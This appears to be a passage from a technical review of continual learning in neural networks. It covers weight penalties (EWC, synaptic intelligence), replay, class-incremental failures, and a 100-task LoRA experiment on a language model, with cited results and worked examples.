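Three tasks may still be too few to tune a penalty that accumulates. The penalty holds the importance from two earlier tasks during the third tuning task, but from 16 during the last of the 17 evaluation tasks. If every task adds about the same amount, the penalty is then eight times as strong as it ever was during tuning, so a λ that suited the short sequence may stop the network from learning late in the long one. The decay in online EWC limits this growth, but the decay rate is another value to tune, and three tasks provide little evidence about how quickly protection should fade over 17.

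### Guessing where a task ends

Without a signal that a task has ended, a learner can refresh its importances and anchor on a fixed schedule. Most refreshes then fall in the middle of a task. Suppose that task A is still going on when the weight from the earlier example stops at 0.5 on its way to 1. Each new interval has enough data for the weight to settle, and online EWC uses λ = 1 without decay. The penalty holds the weight at 0.75 in the second interval. Every refresh adds another 4 to the importance, so later intervals end at 0.83, 0.875 and 0.9. After k intervals the weight is still 1/(2k) short of the minimum, because the penalty counts the early value of 0.5 as evidence, which later data must outweigh.

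A decay helps here. With γ = 0.5, the same intervals end at 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. But the decay now applies at every refresh, whether or not the task has changed. Even at γ = 0.95, a task's importance falls below 1% of its original value after 90 refreshes, and refreshes during a long stretch of a single new task count towards that total.

Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars suggested a better cue in *Task-free continual learning* (2019). Their learner tracks its recent loss and updates the importances when the loss levels off. This cue also suits the anchor, because a flat loss suggests that the weights are near a minimum. On a short stream the loss may never level off, and then the learner protects no weights.

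Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, tested online EWC on simulated bodies that learn to walk or run while their mass slowly drifts. They recomputed the Fisher information every 10,000 steps (one episode), and the mass changed every ten episodes. They tried five values of λ between 12 and 175, and 25 worked best. The agent with EWC earned more reward than agents that regularly reset some of their weights to stay adaptable. It also did better than a reset method in a set of 3D rooms with slippery floors.

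This result is weaker support for EWC than it sounds. Resetting the least-used units mostly did not improve on the ordinary agent and failed completely on the humanoid body, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The test also scored performance under current conditions, which measures retention only indirectly, when the mass drifts back to an earlier value. Finally, the agent could see examples more than once, because its replay buffer held a million experiences from a training run of two million steps.

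EWC did worse than a method called *synaptic consolidation*, which does not use importances. Each weight becomes the first in a chain of copies, nine in the main experiments. Gradient descent changes only the first copy, and every copy drifts towards its neighbours, more slowly the further along the chain it is. The slow copies pull the weight back towards its earlier values over several timescales, so the method needs no task boundaries. In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, its advantage over EWC was clearest on the two most complex bodies, and versions with six or more copies did better than versions with three. It uses more memory than online EWC and slows down training, since the learner has to update the copies one after another.

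Sawada and Tani tested synaptic intelligence on a harder task, using a robot, in *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity* (2026). They taught a randomly initialised network three repeating two-arm movements by guiding the robot's arms. For the controlled comparisons, they used recordings of this guidance, with 6,000 observations per session and random switches between the movements. After each observation, the network predicted the next 3,000 steps of movement.

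They measured *coverage*, the share of these predictions that contained all three movements, and *retention*, the share that still contained a movement missing from the last 500 observations. For synaptic intelligence, they accumulated the importance continuously:

A ← 0.999999·A + (fall in loss credited to the weight in this update)

B ← B + (change in the weight)²

Ω = A / (B + 0.000001).

| Method | Coverage | Retention |
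|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence, best c | 28.8% | 0.4% |
| Learning rate gated by prediction error | 45.9% | 23.1% |

Weak penalties left retention near zero, strong ones stopped the network from learning any of the movements, and no strength in between was useful.

Two features of this variant make it likely to fail, however well the original method works. The anchor stays at the random initial weights, so the penalty pulls the network back towards a state in which it had learned no movements. The importance is also calculated by dividing by the sum of the squared steps, whereas Zenke and colleagues divided by the square of the total distance travelled. With plain gradient descent and step size γ, each update adds γg² to A and γ²g² to B. Apart from the tiny constants, Ω is then 1/γ for every weight, so the penalty is uniform. Sawada and Tani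 used Adam, which restores some difference between weights because it rescales each weight's step. They ran synaptic intelligence with only one network initialisation per stream, against five for the main conditions, and limit their conclusion to this version of the method.

The test was also easier than a strict single pass, because the network made five weight updates after each observation, using a window of the last 500. Each observation could therefore influence up to 2,500 updates. Even so, the network with a constant learning rate forgot a movement almost as soon as its observations left the window.

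Sawada and Tani's own method changes the learning rate for the whole network instead of protecting individual weights. The rate is high when the network predicts recent observations badly and close to zero when it predicts them well, so the network stops overwriting old movements once it has learned the current one. They chose the thresholds for this gate by trying several pairs on the same ten recorded streams, which may have inflated its score. However, a constant learning rate with the same average gave only 0.2% retention, and replaying the gate's values in shuffled order gave 0.5%.

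## One classifier for all classes: why the penalties fail

The penalty methods can fail even when the learner has plenty of time on each task, clear task boundaries and a well-tuned λ. They fail worst in the class-incremental setting, where the network must choose among all the classes it has seen. Van de Ven and Tolias showed this in *Three scenarios for continual learning* by running the same five digit-classification tasks in all three settings.

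### The same digits, tested three ways

The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained on each pair of digits for 2,000 batches of 128 images, or about 21 passes through that pair's data. Each task therefore came up only once, but its examples were repeated. The output layer had one head per pair of digits when the task was given, two shared outputs in the even-or-odd setting, and ten outputs when the network had to identify the digit.

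The comparison also included distillation, which preserves the old network's outputs on the new task's images, and replay, in which a second network generated images resembling the old digits. The table gives final average accuracy over 20 runs.

| Method | Task named | Even or odd | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Online EWC | 99.1% | 64.3% | 20.0% |
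| Synaptic intelligence | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
| Distillation | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Replay of generated digits | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| All tasks together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

A network that recognises 8s and 9s but labels every other digit as 8 or 9 scores 20% in the last column, so the penalties achieved nothing there. In the even-or-odd test, if EWC got 99% on the last pair, it averaged about 55% on the four earlier pairs, where guessing scores 50%.

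On ten permutations of the digits, the penalties scored 94–96% in the first two settings. When each permutation's digits counted as new classes, 100 in all, EWC scored 25.0%, synaptic intelligence 29.3% and online EWC 33.9%, compared with 17.3% for plain training and 92.2% for replay. Distillation did worse than plain training when the network was given the permutation's identity, probably because scrambled images from a new task reveal little about how the network treats images from old tasks.

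These results are from 2019, and later tests have mostly confirmed them. The next table covers only the setting in which the network must tell all classes apart. The networks that classified photographs had lower layers pretrained on other images and then frozen.

| Study | Images | Plain training | EWC | Synaptic intelligence | Replay of stored images | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
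| van de Ven and colleagues | Split MNIST | 19.9% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 98.2% |
| van de Ven and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 7.7% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 37.6% | 49.8% |
| de Haan and colleagues | Split MNIST | 19.3% | 19.8% | 19.7% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
| de Haan and colleagues | Split CIFAR-10 | 19.6% | 20.9% | 19.8% | 62.3% | 92.2% |
| de Haan and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 10.5% | 60.0% |

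Only the 2026 study by de Haan and colleagues included online EWC, which scored within half a point of EWC on all three of the study's datasets. Replay stored 100 images per class in the first study, which is a fifth of the training set for CIFAR-100, but only 200 images in total in the second.

### Classes that never appear together

Suppose the first task is to tell white cats from black cats, and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. A network can solve both tasks by looking only at colour. Even if a penalty preserves everything it learned, such a network still can't tell a white cat from a white dog, because neither task required it to. This doesn't matter when the network is told which task an image belongs to, but choosing among all four animals requires telling species apart as well as colours.

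The example comes from *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Stoian and Filliat, 2019), and van de Ven and colleagues give the same explanation for their results. Split MNIST has 45 pairs of digits to tell apart, but only five appear together in a task. The share of pairs that appear together may also help to explain why Liu and Chang's EWC-DR did so much better on CIFAR-100 when the first task held half the classes than when the classes were split into 20 equal tasks. In the first sequence, 29% of all pairs of classes fall within one task, compared with 4% in the second.

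Training on new classes also damages the outputs for the old ones. If the new task contains only 2s and 3s, the correct value for output 0 is zero on every image, so whenever the network gives an image some probability of being a 0, training pushes that output down. An image of a 0 would push it back up, but the task contains none. Meanwhile, the outputs for the new classes rise, and no training example teaches the network to keep them low on old images. When de Haan and colleagues inspected the errors of online EWC, nearly all the probability had moved to the newest task.

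Farquhar and Gal trained networks on split MNIST, which presents the digits in pairs, with one output per digit. When tested on all ten digits, both EWC and variational continual learning recognised only the latest pair. But when Farquhar and Gal ignored every output outside the correct pair, variational continual learning did about as well as replay. Some of the old knowledge had survived, since the network could still tell a 0 from a 1 when the other eight outputs were ignored.

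### The argument of Lesort and colleagues

Lesort and colleagues turned this explanation into a formal argument. Let φ(x) be the activity of the last hidden layer for image x, and Aᵢ the weights from that layer to output i. The score for class i is the product ⟨φ(x), Aᵢ⟩, and the network picks the class with the highest score. It classifies every image correctly if the right class's score is always higher than each other class's score. With an old task and a new one, these conditions fall into four groups.

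| | Against old classes | Against new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Old images | Learned in the old task, and assumed to survive thanks to the penalty | Never checked |
| New images | The learner can check them now | The learner can check them now |

The upper right cell requires an old image and the weights of a new output at the same time. The learner never has both, because the old images are gone by the time the new outputs exist. So even a penalty that preserves the old task perfectly can't ensure that the network classifies old images correctly.

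Their numerical example has two tasks of two classes each, with one image per class and only two features. Classes 0 and 1 have the features (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Training on the first task gives their outputs the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which then stay frozen. Classes 2 and 3 have the features (0, −2) and (−3, −2), and training on the second task gives their outputs the weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3), which separate the two classes. But the class 0 image scores 1 on its own output and 4 on output 3, so the network classifies it as class 3.

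The example is a little unfair, because the second task compares only the two new outputs with each other. In most class-incremental experiments the new images compete against all outputs, and by that standard these weights are wrong for the new images too. The class 3 image scores 3 on output 0 and −3 on its own output. Letting all four outputs compete repairs this without removing the problem. Give output 2 the weights (0, −1) and consider two choices for output 3:

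| Weights of output 3 | Class 3 image: own score, best rival | Class 0 image: own score, best rival |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −0.5) | 4, 3 | 1, 0.5 |
| (−3, −0.5) | 10, 3 | 1, 2.5 |

The first choice classifies all four images correctly. The second misclassifies the class 0 image but has a lower loss on the new task, because it classifies the class 3 image correctly by a wider margin and the scores of the class 2 image don't change. Training on the new task therefore moves away from the first choice.

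Lesort and colleagues also tested the argument on three ten-class datasets in sequence: handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. The network trained for five epochs on each. When the dataset was named at test time, EWC and two other methods that protect old knowledge without storing data clearly outperformed plain training. When it was not named, they did little better than plain training, although EWC with the Kronecker approximation had a small and unstable lead. Replay with 100 stored images per class worked in both cases. The team tuned λ with the dataset named and reused that value when it was not, which puts the penalties at a disadvantage, but the studies that tuned λ for each setting found the same failure.

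### Does the argument hold for every penalty?

The argument depends on the new outputs not existing during the old task. If the network instead has all its outputs from the start, the first task trains the output for "2" to stay low on images of 0 and 1, and this becomes part of the loss that the penalty is meant to preserve.

Heckel's proof that a penalty with the full curvature matrix can match joint training in linear models also applies to classes that never appear together, provided that the target for each absent class is zero. The curvature matrix in such a model summarizes the old images' features, which supplies the information missing from the upper right cell. Lesort and colleagues therefore have not shown that every penalty must fail.

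Having all the outputs from the start makes little difference in practice, as van de Ven and colleagues found when they tried both versions. The likely reason is the vanishing importance that weakens EWC on well-learned tasks. Suppose that after the first task the network gives an image of a 0 a probability of 0.999 for "0" and 0.001 for "2". The Fisher information for a constant added to the score of "2" is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. If later training raises that constant by 10, the EWC penalty with λ = 1 is ½ × 0.001 × 10² = 0.05. The loss on the image rises by about 3.1, because the network now gives "2" a probability of 96%. The penalty does discourage confusing 0 with 2, but for a change of this size it is only about a sixtieth of the rise in loss. A larger λ would correct the penalty on this constant, but it would also strengthen the penalty on every other weight by the same factor.

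Synaptic intelligence has a similar problem, since it assigns no importance to weights that don't move. The weights leading to an absent class's output may start near zero and stay there, yet raising them could change the predicted class of every old image.

de Haan and colleagues explain the failure differently. They split the gradient from a new image into a part that teaches the new class and a part that suppresses the old outputs. The second part differs from image to image, whereas a penalty depends only on the weights and adds the same correction for every image. They conclude that no penalty can cancel the suppression, however accurate its curvature.

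That conclusion seems too strong. The true loss on the old task also depends only on the weights, and adding it to the new task's loss gives joint training, which works. Their experiment is better evidence than their argument. They trained a small network on two pairs of digits, using a penalty with the full Fisher matrix instead of the diagonal. The loss over all four digits fell at first, levelled off and then rose again, as it did with ordinary EWC. So storing the off-diagonal terms is not enough, at least when the learner measures them once, at the end of the old task.

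Their own method, which feeds the penalty into the activity of the units, reached 51.4% on split MNIST and 50.2% on split CIFAR-10 without storing any images. The other penalty methods reached 20%, and replay with 200 images scored higher than all of them. This result is consistent with Lesort and colleagues, who showed only that the right answer on old images isn't guaranteed. On the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the method scored 8.8%, and every training step takes a lot of computation because the activity must settle first.

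### Treating the output layer separately

If much of the damage happens in the output layer, a learner can treat that layer separately, for example by correcting the new classes' exaggerated scores after training. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes several such methods and notes that they often need stored examples or a copy of the earlier network.

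AR1 needs neither. Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, combined synaptic intelligence with two sets of output weights, one temporary and one permanent. For each new group of classes, the learner does the following:

1. Set all the temporary output weights to zero.
2. Train them on the new classes with no penalty, while synaptic intelligence protects the layers below.
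3. Subtract the average of all the temporary weights from those of each new class, and copy the result into the permanent set.

The network uses the permanent set at test time. Training on new classes can't lower the permanent weights of old ones, and the subtraction keeps the scores of different groups on a similar scale. Starting from zero avoids the confident wrong answers that random output weights sometimes produce at first, whose errors disturb the lower layers.

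Maltoni and Lomonaco tested AR1 on CORe50, a collection of about 165,000 video frames of 50 household objects. Each object was filmed in 11 short sessions with different backgrounds and lighting, and three of the sessions serve as the test set. They used GoogLeNet, pretrained on the large ImageNet image collection. The network learned ten objects in the first step and five in each of the next eight, with only two passes through each group's images. Every test covered all 50 objects.

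| Method on CORe50 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 9–10% |
| AR1 | about 70% |
| All 50 objects together | 91.3% |

Plain training finished with about the same score as a network that recognises only the last five objects. Maltoni and Lomonaco call the gap between AR1 and joint training "not large", but AR1 makes more than three times as many errors. AR1 was competitive with replay methods that had small memories, though those methods mostly used settings carried over from other datasets.

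The separate output weights seem to account for most of the gain. A version that froze the lower layers after the first group, and so did not use synaptic intelligence, beat EWC, synaptic intelligence and distillation with this network. Adding synaptic intelligence let the lower layers keep adapting, which raised accuracy further.

EWC by itself also learned steadily on CORe50, unlike in the tests on digits. For this, Maltoni and Lomonaco had to average the importances over the groups, cap the largest ones and cut the learning rate after the first group to less than a fiftieth of its starting value. Without such changes, EWC and synaptic intelligence either failed to learn consistently or forgot too much.

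Pretraining partly explains AR1's success, but it isn't sufficient. The photograph tests in 2022 and 2026 also started from pretrained layers. With those layers, a network could reach 92.2% on CIFAR-10 when all the classes were available, but networks trained with the penalties still scored about 20%. Good features make the classes separable, but the output layer must still learn the boundaries between them.

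AR1 probably distinguishes classes the way *template-based* methods do. These methods store a description of each class and pick the one that best fits the image, so they compare classes at test time and need no joint training. When the output weights start at zero, the first update sets each class's weights to a multiple of its summed features, minus a share of the total for all the images, which already gives a rough template. A purer version, which trains a separate generative model for each class, scored 46.8% on CIFAR-100 in the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, close to the 49.8% for joint training.

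A harder version of CORe50 also tests the missing-comparison explanation. In *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches*, Lomonaco, Maltoni and Pellegrini split the data into 391 steps. Each step after the first contained about 300 frames of a single object, so there was nothing to compare it with. Accuracy initially stayed below 17%, and they suspected the lack of other classes. The main cause turned out to be batch normalisation, which relies on the statistics of the current batch. The network learned well when they replaced it with a variant that relies on running averages. Objects did return in later steps, so the test was not strictly class-incremental, but it showed that a pretrained network with a separate output layer can learn from one class at a time.

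### Tests that hid the problem

Early tests rarely exposed this failure, so researchers could overlook it for some time. In the photograph experiments that introduced synaptic intelligence, the network was given the task label at test time. When Maltoni and Lomonaco reran that sequence with a single output layer, average accuracy fell by more than 30 points for every method they tried in both settings.

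Farquhar and Gal proposed five requirements for a fair test. New tasks should resemble old ones, all tasks should share the same outputs, the learner should not be told which task it faces at test time, it should not retrain freely on old tasks, and there should be more than two tasks. They wrote in 2018 that no penalty method had done well in a test that met all five. Split MNIST with a single output layer is the simplest such test. Replay from a generative model was almost perfect on it. Variational continual learning improved only when it could train on 40 stored examples from each task, and the gain seemed to come entirely from those examples.

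Farquhar and Gal then dropped the requirements one at a time. Every method looked good when each task had its own output head, or when the model was told the task at test time. The penalties still failed when the tasks were repeated several times. Farquhar and Gal warned against moving to harder images before fixing the experimental design, because replacing digits with clothing lowered the scores but did not change the ranking of the methods much.

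In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, Hsu and colleagues found that simple baselines, such as a uniform penalty, the optimiser Adagrad or a small store of old examples, did about as well as the specialised methods of the time. Adagrad gradually shrinks the steps of weights that have received large gradients, so it gives those weights crude protection without estimating their importance.

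Telling the network which task it faces is sometimes realistic. A company may know which customer sent a request, and a robot's current job may be known. But the penalties then need to outperform separate networks for each task. When van de Ven and colleagues named the task on CIFAR-100, EWC raised accuracy from 61.4% to 76.3%. Ten smaller networks, which shared the same frozen lower layers and split the remaining weights between them, reached 76.8%.

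## A language model taught 100 tasks in sequence

Most of the experiments so far used small networks and no more than 20 tasks. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zheyuan Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University taught 100 tasks in a row to Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with four billion weights.

Each task is a set of questions whose answers the model must memorize. The model keeps no questions from earlier tasks, and the test doesn't identify which task a question comes from. Training makes a single pass over the tasks, with ten passes over the questions within each. For a task of 100 questions in batches of eight, that is about 130 updates. The test repeats the training questions word for word, so a model that passes it could still fail on a paraphrase.

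The team built three versions of the sequence:

- *Random codes.* The model learns 10,000 six-character keys, each with a four-character value. The characters come from a set of 62 letters and digits, so a guess is right about once in 15 million tries.
- *Invented facts.* A related model wrote 10,000 questions about things that don't exist. Each task covers one topic, such as fictional lighthouses and their keepers.
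- *Real facts.* These 5,000 questions come from ten public collections, including trivia, school science and medicine. The team discarded any question that the model answered correctly in one of five attempts before training.

### Adapters, replay and penalties

Zhang and colleagues trained the model with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it holds 6.6 million numbers. At the rank of 32 they used, A and B together hold 164,000.

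The learner can reuse A and B from task to task in two ways, both of which keep storage constant. In *shared LoRA*, it keeps training the same pair, so all 100 tasks have to fit into one low-rank change. In *merged LoRA*, it adds the product BA to W after each task and starts again with a random A and a B of zeros, so the new pair changes nothing until training begins.

The team combined these with three kinds of protection, the first of which is generated replay. Every training text begins with the same special token, so the model learns to write complete questions and answers when given only that token. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model writes 300 such texts. While the learner trains on the new questions, it also trains to match the copy's predictions on these texts. By the last task of the random codes, 300 texts can cover at most 3% of the 9,900 earlier pairs.

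Self-distillation also uses a frozen copy, but compares its predictions with the current model's on the new task's questions. The third protection is a weight penalty, either synaptic intelligence or online EWC without decay. The penalties apply to the entries of A and B, not to the four billion original weights.

Combining the options in every possible way gave 90 candidates, 30 of which used online EWC. To save computation, the team kept only the best 45 after 10 tasks, 23 after 20 and 10 after 50. Every candidate that reached 100 tasks combined replay with merged LoRA. The winner on each dataset also used synaptic intelligence, so the main comparison tested online EWC only by itself. That comparison used a different task order from the search. The search tried four replay settings but only one strength for each penalty, which may have disadvantaged the penalties.

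### What the model remembered

The table gives final average accuracy over all 100 tasks, averaged over three runs. Rows that don't mention merged LoRA use shared LoRA.

| Method | Random codes | Invented facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Online EWC | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Merged LoRA | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
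| Self-distillation | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Replay and merged LoRA | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
| Replay, merged LoRA and synaptic intelligence | 15.7% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| All four | 18.5% | 41.8% | 44.3% |

Plain fine-tuning scored about as well as a model that knew only the latest task. It averaged 1.2% over the three datasets, compared with 8.1% for replay, the best single method, and 34.9% for all four methods together. Zhang and colleagues call the full combination their best because it was the only one in the top three on every dataset, though leaving out self-distillation gave a higher average, 37.2%.

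Replay and merged LoRA make each other much more effective. On the real facts, their separate gains over plain fine-tuning add up to 13.9 points, but together they gain 46.9. One plausible reason is that merging gives each task new directions in which to change the weights, while replay discourages changes that would damage earlier answers.

To measure each method's contribution, the team ran all 16 combinations of synaptic intelligence, self-distillation, replay and merged LoRA, and compared the eight runs that include a method with the eight that don't. Synaptic intelligence added 0.3 points on the random codes, 5.8 on the invented facts and 6.3 on the real ones. The first figure is indistinguishable from zero. Replay added 9.5, 18.5 and 19.3 points, and merged LoRA 5.9, 14.9 and 20.5. Synaptic intelligence by itself gained at most 3.4 points over plain fine-tuning, so most of its value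 came from working alongside the others. (Wiest's stricter test on three language tasks had also found no benefit from penalties alone.)

Online EWC by itself retained more of the invented facts than synaptic intelligence did, but it made new tasks harder to learn. Accuracy just after training on a task averaged 86% on the random codes and 89% on the invented facts, compared with 97% and 96% for plain fine-tuning. The team rescaled each task's Fisher information to the average size of the first task's and added it to the total without decay, so by the hundredth task the average importance was 99 times its value after the first. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor learning to merged LoRA, but their tables list online EWC without merged LoRA, so the accumulating penalty is a likelier cause. Runs on the random codes also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

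The team also measured *half-life*, the number of later tasks after which accuracy on a task falls below half its initial value. With plain fine-tuning, the half-life was one task for the random codes and invented facts and two for the real facts. The best single method raised it to 4 tasks for the random codes, 6 for the invented facts and 11 for the real facts, and the best combination raised it to 19, 32 and 44. The full combination matched the best on the random codes and invented facts and reached 32 on the real facts.

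These half-lives are still short compared with the 100-task sequence. On the random codes, the full combination answered 37.0% correctly over the last 50 tasks and 18.5% over all 100, so it had forgotten essentially everything from the first 50. The same calculation gives an accuracy on the first 50 tasks of about 18% for the invented facts and about 16% for the real facts.

### Penalties on factors that no longer exist

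Merged LoRA causes a problem for the weight penalties. When the learner replaces A and B after a merge, the team's code keeps the old anchors and importances and applies them to the new entries in the same rows and columns.

A model with one weight shows what goes wrong. The weight is w + ba, starting at w = 0, a = 1 and b = 0. Training on the first task raises b to 2, and so the total to 2. Merging then sets w to 2 and b to 0, and a gets a new random value, say −0.5. The old penalty still pulls b towards 2 and a towards 1. If both reach those values, the total becomes 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, which adds the first task's update a second time. If only b does, the total is 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1, which undoes half of that update. With shared LoRA, the same penalty would correctly hold the total at 2.

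The importances also need converting. A change of d in b now changes the total weight by −0.5d, so if the total weight has importance h, b's importance should be 0.25h. In a real matrix, each entry of B affects a whole row of W, and the converted importances would include off-diagonal terms that neither penalty stores.

The measured harm was smaller than the example might suggest. On the random codes, combining synaptic intelligence with merged LoRA gave about 3 points less than their separate effects would predict, and on the other two datasets the difference was close to zero. On those two, the penalty may still help by restraining the size or direction of each new update, even though its importances no longer refer to the right quantities. The experiments don't test this explanation.

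### What the model lost

Remembering the 100 tasks better did not preserve the model's earlier abilities. The team tested those abilities on three sets of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge, on which the original model averaged 69.4%. The winning combination with merged LoRA averaged 13.0% after the invented facts and 13.4% after the real facts. After the random codes, it scored below 8%, and it did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice knowledge questions.

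O-LoRA, which keeps a separate frozen pair of matrices for every task, retained more general ability than merged LoRA, averaging 26.8% after the invented facts and 28.8% after the real ones. It retained what it learned from the tasks about as well as merged LoRA, but its storage grows with the number of tasks.

The set-up gave general ability little protection. All three protections were off during the first task. The importances started at zero, so the penalties never accounted for pretraining. The special token prompted the model to write texts like those in the tasks. A learner could estimate importances from general text before the first task, but these experiments didn't include that.

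### Why a fixed network fills up

Online EWC struggles with new tasks because any penalty that keeps accumulating in a network of fixed size leaves less room for them. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, calculate how quickly this room shrinks in a simple case that extends the pattern-memorising network from the EWC paper.

Each task consists of one random input pattern with a yes-or-no answer. A fixed random layer of M units turns the pattern into a list of activities x, whose squared length is about 1. Only the output weights W learn, and the network's answer is Wx, which should equal the target y. The calculation assumes that the patterns are unrelated and that each task adds an average importance of 1/M to every weight, without decay. At task t the loss is then

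½(Wx − y)² + ½(t/M)|W − W_old|².

Setting the slope to zero gives

W = W_old + (y − W_old x)xᵀ / (t/M + 1).

The network stores a fraction 1/(t/M + 1) of the needed correction. With 100 hidden units, this fraction is 91% at task 10, 50% at task 100 and 10% at task 900. Once t is much larger than M, it falls in proportion to 1/t.

The falling share divides the network's capacity equally among the patterns, so it isn't a flaw in itself. The penalty can't increase that capacity. On average, storing the pattern for task s erases a fraction 1/(M + s) of what the network held before. A pattern stored at task t with strength M/(M + t) therefore fades to M/(M + T) after T tasks, whatever t was. With 100 units and 100 tasks, every pattern ends at half strength. Plain training would store the last pattern at full strength and leave the first at 37%.

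With decay at γ = 0.95, total importance can't exceed 20/M, so a network with 100 units always stores at least 83% of each correction, but it forgets the oldest patterns.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested fixed networks with EWC on permuted digits. After ten permutations, a network with two hidden layers and about 13,000 weights reached 41.9%, and one with 55,000 weights reached 73.3%. Their own method, which adds units when all of a layer's existing units are in use and important, reached 79.4% with about 49,000 weights. On 50 permutations it finished at only about 48%, but still beat the two fixed networks in that comparison.

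These experiments don't test the formula directly, because the networks kept a running average of importance instead of a sum, and an average can't grow without limit. Network size also matters less in short sequences of related tasks. On five CIFAR-10 tasks with pretrained features, networks with 82,000 to 1.5 million weights all scored about 85%.

### Penalties and replay for factual knowledge

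The language model with synaptic intelligence could still learn new tasks. It answered at least 95% of each task's questions correctly just after training on that task, but later could answer almost none of them. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

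In the model, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, as in "John's major was Math". Each word or part of a word adds to the score of every possible answer, and the model's attention determines how much that word or part counts. Training moves the scores towards values set by how often words and answers occur together in the current text. If the new text contains none of the old facts, the scores end at the values for the new text, whatever they were before.

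A quadratic penalty moves the minimum, as the two-weight example showed, and Wang and colleagues' own equations include a term for this. Their claim that a penalty changes how fast the scores approach this end point, but not where it lies, is therefore too strong in general. They argue more convincingly that the model can retain what it knows about a word only if every score attached to that word is well protected.

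Suppose that after training on the old text, the model gives "Math" a score of 5 for John and "Law" a score of 0, so it picks "Math" with a probability of 99%. EWC protects the "Math" score perfectly but leaves the "Law" score free to change. If new facts about other people named John raise the "Law" score to 8, the probability of "Math" falls to 5%, although its score has not changed. The unused outputs in class-incremental learning fail for a similar reason.

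Replay mixes old text into the training data. If a share α of the data is new, the model learns frequencies equal to α times the new ones plus 1 − α times the old ones. Training therefore leads to a solution that includes the old facts, so replay doesn't need stored importance values to protect them.

To test the theory, the team pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then continued training on 20,000 new people. EWC slowed the early forgetting, and a stronger penalty slowed it more, but the model ended up retaining no more of its old knowledge than it would have without EWC. A very strong penalty could do further damage.

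Replay helped, but how much depended heavily on the quality of the generated texts. With equal amounts of new and generated text, a model with 160 million weights gave the correct first token of an old fact 21% of the time when a special token prompted the generation, and 56% of the time when the prompts were the snippets of new text that the model attended to most. The 56% fell to 22% when generated text made up only a tenth of the mixture. The model had scored about 95% before the continued training, so even with the better prompts it lost much of its old knowledge.

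The theory leaves out much of a real language model, including the layers between attention and output. The biographies are synthetic, and the EWC tests used small models. In that setting, EWC failed to preserve thousands of separate facts, which is harder than preserving a general skill.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining updates a language model with large amounts of new, unlabelled text, such as text in another language or from a later year. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes replay as widely used and often effective for this. For example, one group built a Japanese model by training Llama 2 further on a mixture of Japanese and English text.

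*Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) describes an experiment that used EWC instead, while updating every weight of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. Estimating each weight's importance from the original pretraining text would require access to that text, so the experiment used MMLU, a collection of academic questions, to find the weights that hold knowledge of particular subjects.

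This makes EWC possible without the original data, but EWC then gives little protection to abilities that the questions don't exercise. The experiment also used the empirical Fisher information, which shrinks on questions the model already answers confidently. At four bytes per number, the anchors and importances take up eight gigabytes for every billion weights.

Larger comparisons have tested penalties alongside other methods. *TiC-LM* (2025) uses 114 successive web crawls, with up to 2.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to train on. In more than 150 experiments, it compared replay, methods that restrict weight change, and changes to the optimiser. It found that trade-offs remained between updating a model continually and retraining it from scratch.

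Another option is to add capacity, as the calculation for random patterns suggests. In *SCALE*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) froze all of a language model's pretrained weights, widened its layers and trained only some of the added parts. After continued pretraining on Korean text, their models forgot less English than the alternatives and made competitive gains on Korean tests.
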